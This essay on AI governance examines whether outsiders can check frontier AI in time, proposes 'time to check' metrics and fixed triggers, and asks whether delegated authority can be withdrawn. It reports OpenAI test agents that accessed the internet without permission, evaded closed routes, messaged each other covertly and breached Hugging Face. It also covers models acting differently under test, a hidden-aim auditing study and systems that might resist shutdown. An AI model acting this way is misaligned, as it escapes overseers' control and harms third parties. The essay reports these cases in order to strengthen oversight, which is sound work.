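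These cases suggest that Rost's condition is a little too strict. Citizens do not need to understand as much as their governors if someone independent does and can argue in public. A superintelligent guardian would have no human peer to take Bernanke's role. Other AI systems might fill it, but they would be useful only if they did not share the guardian's errors or cooperate with it. Two models from the same developer, trained on much the same text, would not be very independent of each other.

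People can sometimes oversee a system more capable than they are, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A small computer program can verify a mathematical proof that it could never have discovered. A chess beginner who can't explain a strong engine's moves can still see that it won. Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS without access to its secret formula by comparing its scores with whether defendants were charged with new crimes over the following two years. In the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, a record of results can be enough to justify following directives people don't understand, if it shows that following them reliably helps people do what they already have reason to do.

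Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI authority, but fears that a superintelligence could shape the statistics people use to judge it. The method also needs many decisions whose results appear soon. Chess games and criminal cases provide thousands of these, but a guardian meant to prevent rare catastrophes would provide very few, so its clean record would prove as little as a private verifier's.

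*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, which avoids having to choose between a guardian and a tool. The paper does not claim that such systems are persons. States and companies are not persons in the ordinary sense either, but the law still has to limit what they do. Each actor could check the others, so AI would not have the final word, although Rost's difficulty would return if one of the four came to understand far more than the rest.

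Much depends on whether people hand off trust to AI systems, decisions, or both. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes the two, and either can happen without the other. A city that lets software time its traffic lights with nobody watching has handed off decisions but little trust. A company whose AI guards every server has handed off a great deal of trust, even if its managers still sign every order.

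The ordinary checks could still work for an AI guardian with a narrow job. If it halted runaway agents within seconds, people could examine its logs the next morning, compare its judgement with other systems' and count its false alarms. Those checks would not work for an AI nanny that decided which technologies the world might have, because nobody would see what the forbidden technologies would have done.

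## Whether anyone can check AI development in time

Reading an AI's logs the next morning helps only if the readers finish before their findings go out of date. Every proposed steward depends to some degree on timely checks like this. If outsiders can keep up with what happens inside the laboratories, supervisors can do their job, and legislatures and citizens' assemblies will have evidence to work with. If they can't, authority will shift to whoever can act without waiting for them: the companies, officials who step in at short notice, or AI systems that watch other AI systems.

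The UN's scientific panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma" in which evidence lags behind AI development and may arrive too late for the decisions that matter most. According to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, the panel also found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Even some outside specialists interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. The bigger tests that stronger models require were also becoming too expensive to run.

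Apart from the expense, these obstacles come from companies' decisions about access, such as giving testers a few days when they could give them a few months. METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, is the best evidence so far of what outsiders can do with more time. Mowshowitz notes that before it began, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found progress on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025. Anthropic's most recently published figure was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models the company had not released. Access let METR give the public a more current picture than Anthropic had, and METR would probably have guessed wrong without it.

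Few people could check METR's conclusion, however. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder for others to verify. The review also took 11 weeks. If the length of tasks that AI models can manage doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 60% in that time.

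### Two months at OpenAI

People inside a laboratory can fall behind too. In May 2026 OpenAI's staff noticed that AI agents in the company's tests were reaching the internet without permission. Staff closed that route, but the agents kept finding others through May and June, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. In early July the agents used an internal software system so heavily that it failed. The managers who handled the failure did not know the agents had been using the system to pass messages to each other.

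Agents were running code on Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore took about two months to work out what the first signs meant, then two days to disclose the breach. Faster reporting rules would have done little in May or June, because the company did not know it had anything serious to report. Rosenbacke and colleagues date the recognition to an audit in July. They suggest recording the time between the first signal and an adequate assessment for every incident. They do not treat two months as typical, since one case cannot establish that.

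The delay does not prove that the agents were too complicated to follow. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. If that was the main problem, outside inspection looks more feasible, because an inspector needs no new science to ask why a test system is connecting to the internet. The inspector does need time to pursue the question and the authority to insist on an answer.

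### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of models. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents are set in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. They chose the word "check" because a team can finish such a review but may never fully understand the model.

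A careful review of a quickly trained model might reasonably take longer than the training. The proposal is therefore to measure the danger of "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly assessed the important problems in the last one. The developer would also publish a rule in advance stating which checks must be complete before its next major step.

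In this invented example, a company has one independent review team, which can settle 10 questions a month. Each of the company's three models raises 40 questions. The company starts work on each new model as soon as the previous one is ready, and builds it faster than the last.

| Model (invented) | Time to build | Questions left from earlier models | New questions | Time to clear them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
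| A | 4 months | 0 | 40 | 4 months |
| B | 3 months | 10 | 40 | 5 months |
| C | 2 months | 30 | 40 | 7 months |

The team settles 30 of A's questions in the three months before B is ready, which leaves 10. B's questions bring the total to 50, and the team settles 20 of them in the two months before C is ready, which leaves 30. The backlog has grown even though the models are no harder to review and the team works as fast as before. The team needs three months to clear it before starting on C, and by then the company may have built another model.

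If a rule barred the company from releasing a model until reviewers had settled every question about the previous one, C would come out in month 8 instead of month 5, counting from the day A was ready. The company could instead pay for a second team of the same size. Together, the two teams would finish with A in two months and with B just as C was ready, so no backlog would build up. The company could then keep its pace, if it could find the reviewers and divide the work between them.

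Thirty open questions about minor quirks may matter less than one about unexplained internet traffic, which is all OpenAI's staff had to go on in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a company go ahead with some questions open if it defined the uncertainty and explicitly accepted it. That exception is sensible, but a company in a hurry could use it for every open question, so an outsider would need to approve each use.

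Companies could also manipulate the numbers by starting the building clock late, stopping it early, or making the review so narrow that it always finishes on time. The proposal would put the independent supervisor in charge of both clocks, and the supervisor would keep the raw logs and publish any change in how it counted. Until such a supervisor exists, companies would have to keep their own clocks and disclose that they do.

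Nobody can tell from the amount an AI produces how long it will take to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which is about scientists who use AI, points out that a short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. The time depends on how new the claim is, what evidence exists, what the checker already knows and how much harm an error could do. Frontier models are hard to check on most of these counts.

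AI systems could take over some of the checking, but so far their help is uneven. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of research tasks that involve monitoring training runs, compared with 35% of those that involve launching them. But watching a run for technical faults is easier than deciding whether a model is trustworthy. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If that pattern lasts, AI will speed up building AI more than it speeds up the parts of checking that need judgement.

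### Triggers fixed in advance

Two older cases suggest that fast decisions often don't require discretion if somebody has thought them through beforehand. The supposed need for discretion is the usual argument for letting companies or officials decide alone.

American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7% below its previous close. They stop for another 15 minutes at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Because the thresholds are set in advance, nobody has to decide during a panic whether to stop trading. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% rule halted trading on four days, and each time the market reopened after 15 minutes.

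The exchanges needed several attempts to get the rule right. They introduced it after the crash of October 1987 and set the first halt at a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones index, then about 12%. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage of the index. The exchanges raised the limits, but not by enough, and on 27 October 1997 trading stopped early for the day after a fall of about 7%. Regulators then approved limits set as percentages.

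China had a worse experience with a rule it introduced in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. Because the limits were so close together, investors rushed to sell after the first halt, before the market could close. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule that week.

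The second case is the first Covid-19 vaccine authorised in the United States. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 20 November 2020, and the agency authorised it three weeks later, on 11 December. Ordinary approval takes many months, and this vaccine did not receive it until August 2021.

The FDA could move that fast because it had already decided what evidence it would accept. Congress had created the emergency power in 2004. In June 2020 the agency said that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases and that the bottom of the plausible range for its effectiveness should be above 30%. In October it added that at least half the participants should have two months of safety data after their last dose. That condition made authorisation before the November election very unlikely, and White House officials reportedly resisted it. Pfizer had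 also published its trial plan, which set the number of infections that would prompt the final analysis. When the count passed that number, 162 of the 170 people infected had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine.

The FDA still used judgement. Its staff reanalysed the trial data, and outside advisers debated the results at a public meeting and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. But the standards set in June and October had narrowed the questions the staff and advisers had to answer in December.

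Earlier that year the FDA had used the same emergency power without such a standard. On 28 March it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had praised, for some hospital patients with Covid-19. The evidence was thin, and the agency withdrew the authorisation on 15 June. Officials acted quickly both times, but by December they had told everyone what evidence they needed. The Commerce Department's withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which took three days and followed no stated standard, looks more like the hydroxychloroquine decision.

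Even when a rule is fixed in advance, somebody has to choose the threshold, measure whether a company has crossed it and verify the measurement. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". Fixing the rule in advance lets people make these choices in public, before anyone knows which company they will hurt.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

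No measure of an AI model's abilities is as reliable as the stock index that every trader sees at the same moment. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that would take a person 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not tell how much further its abilities went. If a law had required a halt at 24 hours, METR could not have said whether the model had reached that limit.

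METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but it still concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Some of the difficulty is technical, such as finding people to attempt tasks that take weeks. The work itself can also be hard to assess, because people may disagree about what a messy job involved or whether anyone did it well.

Anthropic has already run into this problem with its own policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company reaches the threshold when AI lets it make two years' progress in one, and by then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its AI development. In August Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it has. METR estimates the speed-up at 1.9 times, but the 95%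 confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the evidence cannot settle whether Cotra is right.

A rule can deal with this by stating who must prove what. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, Anthropic could not show that the speed-up was below 2, and a regulator could not show that it was above 2. The FDA put the burden on the applicant when it set a minimum for the bottom of the plausible range. An AI rule that did the same would sometimes stop harmless work, but it would also give companies a strong reason to pay for better measurements.

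Testing AI also differs from testing vaccines or tracking share prices, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it, which makes the measurement misleading. A virus does not react to the design of a vaccine trial. Investors do react to the rules for halting a market, and in China their rush to sell helped push prices down to the limit that closed the market, but the index still reported those prices accurately. The UN panel says the problem with AI is "not only a question of speed", because safeguards that work today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. A longer review would not fix that unless the reviewers also found better methods.

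The FDA also knew what to count. Covid-19 was a known disease, and a trial could compare infections in two groups. Nobody can list all the ways a new model might do harm, so any threshold will miss some. But some warning signs are easier to observe than capability, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or altering its own logs. A rule can require an automatic pause when one of them appears. After the attack, OpenAI introduced automatic pauses for unresolved alerts, which come close to this. A rule in May that stopped the tests until somebody had explained the traffic might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but only if that person had investigated further than staff did at the time.

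Automatic pauses suit mistakes that people can still correct. A company can restart a test or a training run, much as an exchange reopens after a trading halt, but it cannot take back published model weights. Releasing weights needs something closer to the vaccine procedure, with the required evidence agreed in advance and the review finished before release. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that when a system acts faster than people can respond, the decision that matters is whether to let it run at all, and they want two people to approve that beforehand.

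Trading halts apply to every American exchange, and a drug company could not sell its vaccine without the FDA's permission, but an AI company that adopts its own triggers binds only itself. Experts also disagree about how fast AI is advancing. Naam argues that AI's real work inside companies lags far behind its test results. If so, reviewers have more time than METR's trend implies, and triggers based on benchmark scores would go off too early.

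### Evidence that would settle the question

Companies publish much more about building than about checking. OpenAI thinks laboratories should have to report how far AI is speeding up its own development, and it already publishes its agents' success rates and its researchers' spending on them. On checking, it reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, while its median researcher's spending on agents rose 62% in a single month. These figures measure different things, so they don't show whether checking is keeping up.

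Four records would come closer:

- time to build and time to check for every frontier model, kept by an outsider who uses the same definitions for each company;
- how many serious questions about one model were still open when work on the next began;
- the dates of the first sign, the first correct explanation and the public report of every serious incident;
- how often outside reviewers with full access reached a different conclusion from the company's staff, and who turned out to be right.

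Companies would have to pool the incident records. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that no single organisation or country sees enough cases to spot every pattern.

Records of past reviews don't include the problems that everyone missed, so a more direct test is to hide a known flaw in a model and time how long reviewers take to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

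A supervisor could repeat the exercise on each new generation of frontier models with different teams and different flaws. If teams with full access usually found the flaw before the company started training the next model, outside supervision would be workable at the present pace. If they found it later, the companies would have to slow down or pay for more reviewers. If they could not find it however long they had, a pause would help only if researchers used it to develop better ways of inspecting models.

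## Whether authority can be taken back

Better inspection would help a steward do its job, but somebody must also be able to take away its authority. Supporters of interim stewardship usually assume that it will end. Amodei calls Anthropic's waiting period an experiment, and even Goertzel gave his AI nanny an expiry date. Critics expect the arrangement to last, because whoever holds authority also influences how easily others can withdraw it. In Dahl's terms, people who meant to delegate authority would find that they had alienated it, meaning that they could no longer take it back.

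The Romans told a story about rulers who were supposed to leave once the law was ready. In 451 BC, according to the historian Livy, they suspended their ordinary magistrates and gave ten men full power for a year to write down the city's laws. The ten did well, but the Romans wanted more laws, so they elected a second board. Appius Claudius, a member of the first, presided over the election and got himself chosen again. The second board stayed on after its year ended and resigned only when the army and the common people walked out of the city. Historians doubt parts of the story, but many later rulers have also used temporary power to stay in office.

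### How temporary authority becomes permanent

Anyone who wants to end a steward's authority has to show that the steward is doing badly, but the steward often holds the evidence. For example, the National Security Agency's test of hacking ability is classified, so outsiders can't show that the test catches the wrong models. A steward can also honestly believe that outsiders would agree with it if they knew what it knew.

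People also come to depend on whoever is in charge. In June 2025 Trump quarrelled with Elon Musk and threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which NASA relied on to fly astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. A government that ran its hospitals and tax offices on one company's AI models would find it just as hard to act against that company.

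A group of stewards that chooses its own successors can outlast all its members. In 1297 the Great Council of Venice largely restricted its membership to families that already belonged, and their descendants governed the city until Napoleon conquered it in 1797. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic's trustees also elect their successors, though for one-year terms.

The last route is to change the rules. China's constitution limited presidents to two terms until March 2018, when the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit. Xi Jinping is now in his third term. AI companies can rewrite their safety policies through a much simpler process.

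A steward can entrench itself without acting in bad faith. It might keep secrets for security, become indispensable by doing its work well, pick successors who share its standards and amend rules that really are out of date. After 20 years, it could be as hard to remove as a steward that had planned to stay.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) became entrenched in several of these ways, and Congress abolished it anyway. In 1946 Congress chose civilian control of atomic energy over a plan that would have given the armed forces a large role, and President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. Five civilian commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval, took over the Manhattan Project's plants the following January. Lilienthal, who had just worked on international control, was the first chairman.

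The 1946 law gave the government a monopoly on owning the material for bombs and the reactors that made it, and kept information about either secret unless the commission released it. Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and required the commission to keep it fully informed. On paper this was a good design, because outsiders appointed the commissioners, public money funded their work, and a standing committee could question them.

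In 1954 Congress replaced the law so that companies could build and run nuclear power stations. The new act made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". The Joint Committee did little to correct this, since its members also wanted reactors and often complained that the AEC was building them too slowly. Other members of Congress knew much less about atomic energy. According to extracts in Arms Control Wonk, Dahl had warned in 1953 that atomic energy was "one of a growing class of situations" unsuited to ordinary democratic processes.

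In 1956 the commission's advisers on reactor safety questioned a plan for an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, between Detroit and Toledo. The commission withheld their report and allowed construction. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the commission to hold public hearings on reactor licences and publish its advisers' reports. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but the accident did not harm the public.

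The commission also hid estimates of how bad an accident could be. A study it published in 1957 put the worst case at 3,400 deaths. Researchers updated the figures in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors that companies were planning, and estimated up to 45,000 deaths. The commission did not release that work until 1973.

By then the commission had lost much of its authority on factual questions. According to a reference article by EBSCO, critics called its double role a conflict of interest, and many thought its rules on reactors, plant siting and the environment were inadequate. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the commission's approach to a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". Public hearings on emergency cooling systems began in 1972 and lasted more than a year. Under questioning from outside critics, some of the commission's own scientists admitted they doubted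 its safety rules.

The oil crisis of 1973 then gave politicians their own reason to act. Nixon wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy, and it made little sense for that agency to license reactors as well. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the official history of the break-up, President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and on 19 January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons. The research and weapons agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

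Congress took 20 years to undo the double task it had created in 1954. It could do so because it still controlled the law and the budget, and because courts and new statutes had forced the release of information. It also didn't have to shut anything down, since the successor agencies kept the laboratories, the staff and most of the rules. The secrecy rules survived too, and the new agencies outlasted efforts in the early 1980s to dismantle them.

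Ending the commission therefore meant moving its powers, which is much easier than abolishing them. Replacing an AI company as steward would be harder, because Congress does not own the models or employ the engineers. Officials planning this would need a successor that could take over the work.

### Emergencies that do not end

American emergency powers should be easier to withdraw than a commission, because they expire. The journalist Becky Little recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including President Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which ended all four and made new ones expire after a year unless the president renewed them.

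Far more than four national emergencies are now in force. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, counted 51 in force on 5 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers*. There were at least 30 in February 2019, according to Aftergood's *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (2019), and 38 two years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Eye on Emergencies* (2021). The oldest, which dates from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979, has lasted 47 years.

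The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists all 91 declarations up to 24 June. Presidents were still renewing 12 that were at least 20 years old. They have revoked many others, and a few lapsed without renewal. Congress has ended one, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023, a month before President Biden planned to end it himself. Even a missed renewal deadline may not end an emergency. In 2018 the Iran emergency declared in 1995 went two months without a valid renewal, and the president then continued it as if it had never expired.

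Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that most of these powers come from Congress rather than the Constitution, so Congress ought to be able to take them back. Under the 1976 act, simple majorities in both houses could end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of procedure in 1983. Congress now has to pass legislation, which the president can veto, and 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto. In 2019 the Senate voted 59 to 41 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

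Under Ackerman's escalator, an emergency would end unless Congress renewed it. At the highest step, 21 senators could block renewal, whereas today 34 can keep an emergency in force for as long as the president wants. Legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver propose that emergencies last 10 to 14 days unless Congress passes a law to continue them. The Brennan Center would allow 30 days.

Presidents also use old emergencies for new purposes. Biden's 2023 order on AI would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. He based that part of the order on an emergency that President Obama had declared over hacking in 2015. In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the 25th year running. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official under George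 W. Bush, on the sanctions that grew out of the attacks. She wrote that renewal continued because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic".

Courts can strike down a use of an emergency power without ending the emergency. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency law Trump had used to impose tariffs did not allow them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026). He gave up those tariffs the same day. A month later he renewed the emergency he had declared to impose most of them.

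### Whether sunset clauses work

Past emergencies suggest that a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it, does little to limit the power when its holder also decides whether to renew it. Research on these clauses is thin. In the abstract of a study, reproduced on Election Law Blog, the legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov writes that there is little evidence about how legislatures use temporary laws in practice.

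Most of the data come from American states, many of which close agencies automatically unless the legislature votes to keep them. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) describes reviews that typically take place every 4 to 12 years. Texas, which has used the system since the 1970s, has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more. Most agencies survive, though often with changes.

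Jones and Quandt compared states from 1963 to 2022. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises their conclusion that sunset laws work best when legislators believe an agency will close unless they choose to renew it. Clauses that close agencies had the most consistent benefits, though these varied between states. Without a credible threat of closure and a serious review, expiry dates become symbolic. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a think tank that wants leaner government and presents the study in its *New Research*. The study measured efficiency rather than abuse of power, but its finding about routine renewal still fits the emergencies well.

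A review also needs evidence. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How States Can Set Effective Sunset Dates for Tax Incentives* (2020) recommends finishing an evaluation of each incentive before it expires. Oregon makes nearly all its tax credits expire every six years, and in 2011 its legislators could use a study of 18 expiring credits.

Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the September 2001 attacks, with 16 of its surveillance powers due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it kept extending the other two. The government had used one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which almost nobody outside government knew until Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. When the power next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress banned bulk collection. Both remaining powers lapsed in March 2020. The expiry dates had no effect for years, but they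 gave Congress an occasion to act once the bulk collection was public.

Sunset clauses can also remove an overseer. After Watergate, Congress created independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials, under a law that needed renewing every five years. Republicans came to hate the law during the Iran-Contra investigation and Democrats during the investigations of President Clinton, and in 1999 both parties let it expire. The threat of expiry can give opponents leverage even when nobody wants the agency to close. In 2017 a dispute in the Texas legislature nearly shut the board that licenses the state's doctors, and the governor had to call a special session to save it. An AI company that wanted weaker supervision could ask its allies in the legislature to create a similar deadlock.

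Jacob Gersen, a legal scholar who studied the laws passed after September 2001, concluded that temporary legislation should be the norm in some fields. Frontier AI seems a good candidate, since legislators will know much more about it in two years than they do now. They could limit the danger of a deadlock over renewal by letting only a steward's strongest powers expire and keeping its right to inspect in place.

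Expiry dates can lead governments to use other powers instead. Six of the 91 emergencies have the same title, "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". Congress had given its export control law an expiry date, and when the law lapsed, presidents declared emergencies to keep the regulations in force. The regulations depended on emergency powers for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, when Congress passed a law without an end date. The Commerce Department used those regulations, now under the 2018 law, to withdraw Anthropic's models in June 2026.

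### Who can remove each steward

The table gives the most direct way to remove each candidate, or to end the particular power it holds.

| Steward | Who can remove it | Step | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advisers | The official who appointed them | Dismissal | A day |
| AI companies | No one directly; legislators can take over some decisions | A new law | Years |
| The US executive | Voters; courts, for a single power | Election; lawsuit | Up to four years; over ten months for the tariffs |
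| Embedded evaluators | The company they assess | Ending or not renewing the agreement | Weeks or months |
| Stakeholder and citizen bodies | The government or group that pays for them | Withdrawing the money | By the next budget |
| International bodies | Member states, each for itself | Notice of withdrawal | Three months to a year in many treaties |
| AI systems | Whoever controls the computers | Switching them off | Seconds, unless the system resists or others depend on it |

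The stewards that are easiest to remove have the least power. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee at once. Anthropic's and OpenAI's trustees can replace directors within weeks. The public cannot replace those trustees, and a state attorney general can usually intervene only if the trustees break the law or the terms of the charity.

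Speed matters more for AI than it did for tariffs. The tariffs lasted 324 days before the court ruled. If METR's trend held, the tasks that AI systems can manage would become about eight times longer over the same period.

The wrong people can also hold the power of removal. A company can drop an evaluator that embarrasses it, while the people the evaluator is meant to protect cannot. Central banks offer a better model. A president appoints the governors of the Federal Reserve for terms of up to 14 years but can dismiss them only for cause, and the Supreme Court ruled against Trump when he tried to remove one, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Prosecutor Warns Supreme Court Will Face New Democratic House Check*. Congress can still change the law that gives the Federal Reserve its powers, so the institution's authority remains revocable even though its individual governors are hard to pressure.

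### Safeguards that have worked

Outside appointment helped reform the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1971 Nixon made James Schlesinger, an economist from the White House budget office, its chairman. Schlesinger accepted the court's ruling on the environmental law instead of appealing, and told industry executives that the commission should serve the public, not fight the industry's political battles. A chairman chosen by the existing commissioners from among themselves would probably have been slower to say so. But the effect of outside appointment depends on who appoints, and the presidents before Nixon had chosen the commissioners who kept the secrets.

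Separate funding protects an overseer from its opponents. Congress had its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment, until 1995, when a new majority ended its funding of about $22 million a year. The law that created the office is still in force, but the office has no staff. The Federal Reserve funds itself, mainly from interest on the bonds it owns, so a hostile Congress cannot quietly cut its budget and would have to vote openly to change its powers. A levy on AI companies could protect a supervisor in a similar way.

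End dates have worked best when nobody can renew them. Since 1951 the US constitution has barred anyone from being elected president a third time, and nobody has been. ICANN's contract with the US government ended on its expiry date, after the arrangements to replace it were ready. If a power may need to continue, the nearest equivalent is an end date that only someone other than the steward can extend.

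Judges and voters can test the reasons that decision-makers publish. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason it had given, enforcing voting rights, appeared to be a pretext. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic contained so little reasoning that a court would have had much less to examine.

A power of removal that nobody has used might not work, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Good evidence that such a power works would be a case in which somebody overruled a steward and the decision held. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release that the chief executive wanted, or Anthropic could renew METR's access after a METR report had prevented a product launch. Neither has happened, and the public would learn more from a single such case than from another description of the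 committee's powers.

Governments could also test whether they can do without a steward. A department that relies on one company's model could switch to another's for a week each year, as hospitals test their emergency generators. If the work stopped, officials would learn how dependent they had become while they could still reduce that dependence.

The executive branch faces a test from January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House of Representatives. House committees can subpoena the unpublished framework for testing frontier models, and the House can refuse to fund the scheme until it gets the document. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, an article on the Pentagon, warns that Congress cannot directly force the executive to obey a statute and has to rely on appropriations, oversight and impeachment. If the administration hands over the framework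 and Congress then votes to continue, change or end it, Americans will have some reason to think that they delegated this power. They will have good reason to doubt it if the framework is still secret when the next president takes office.
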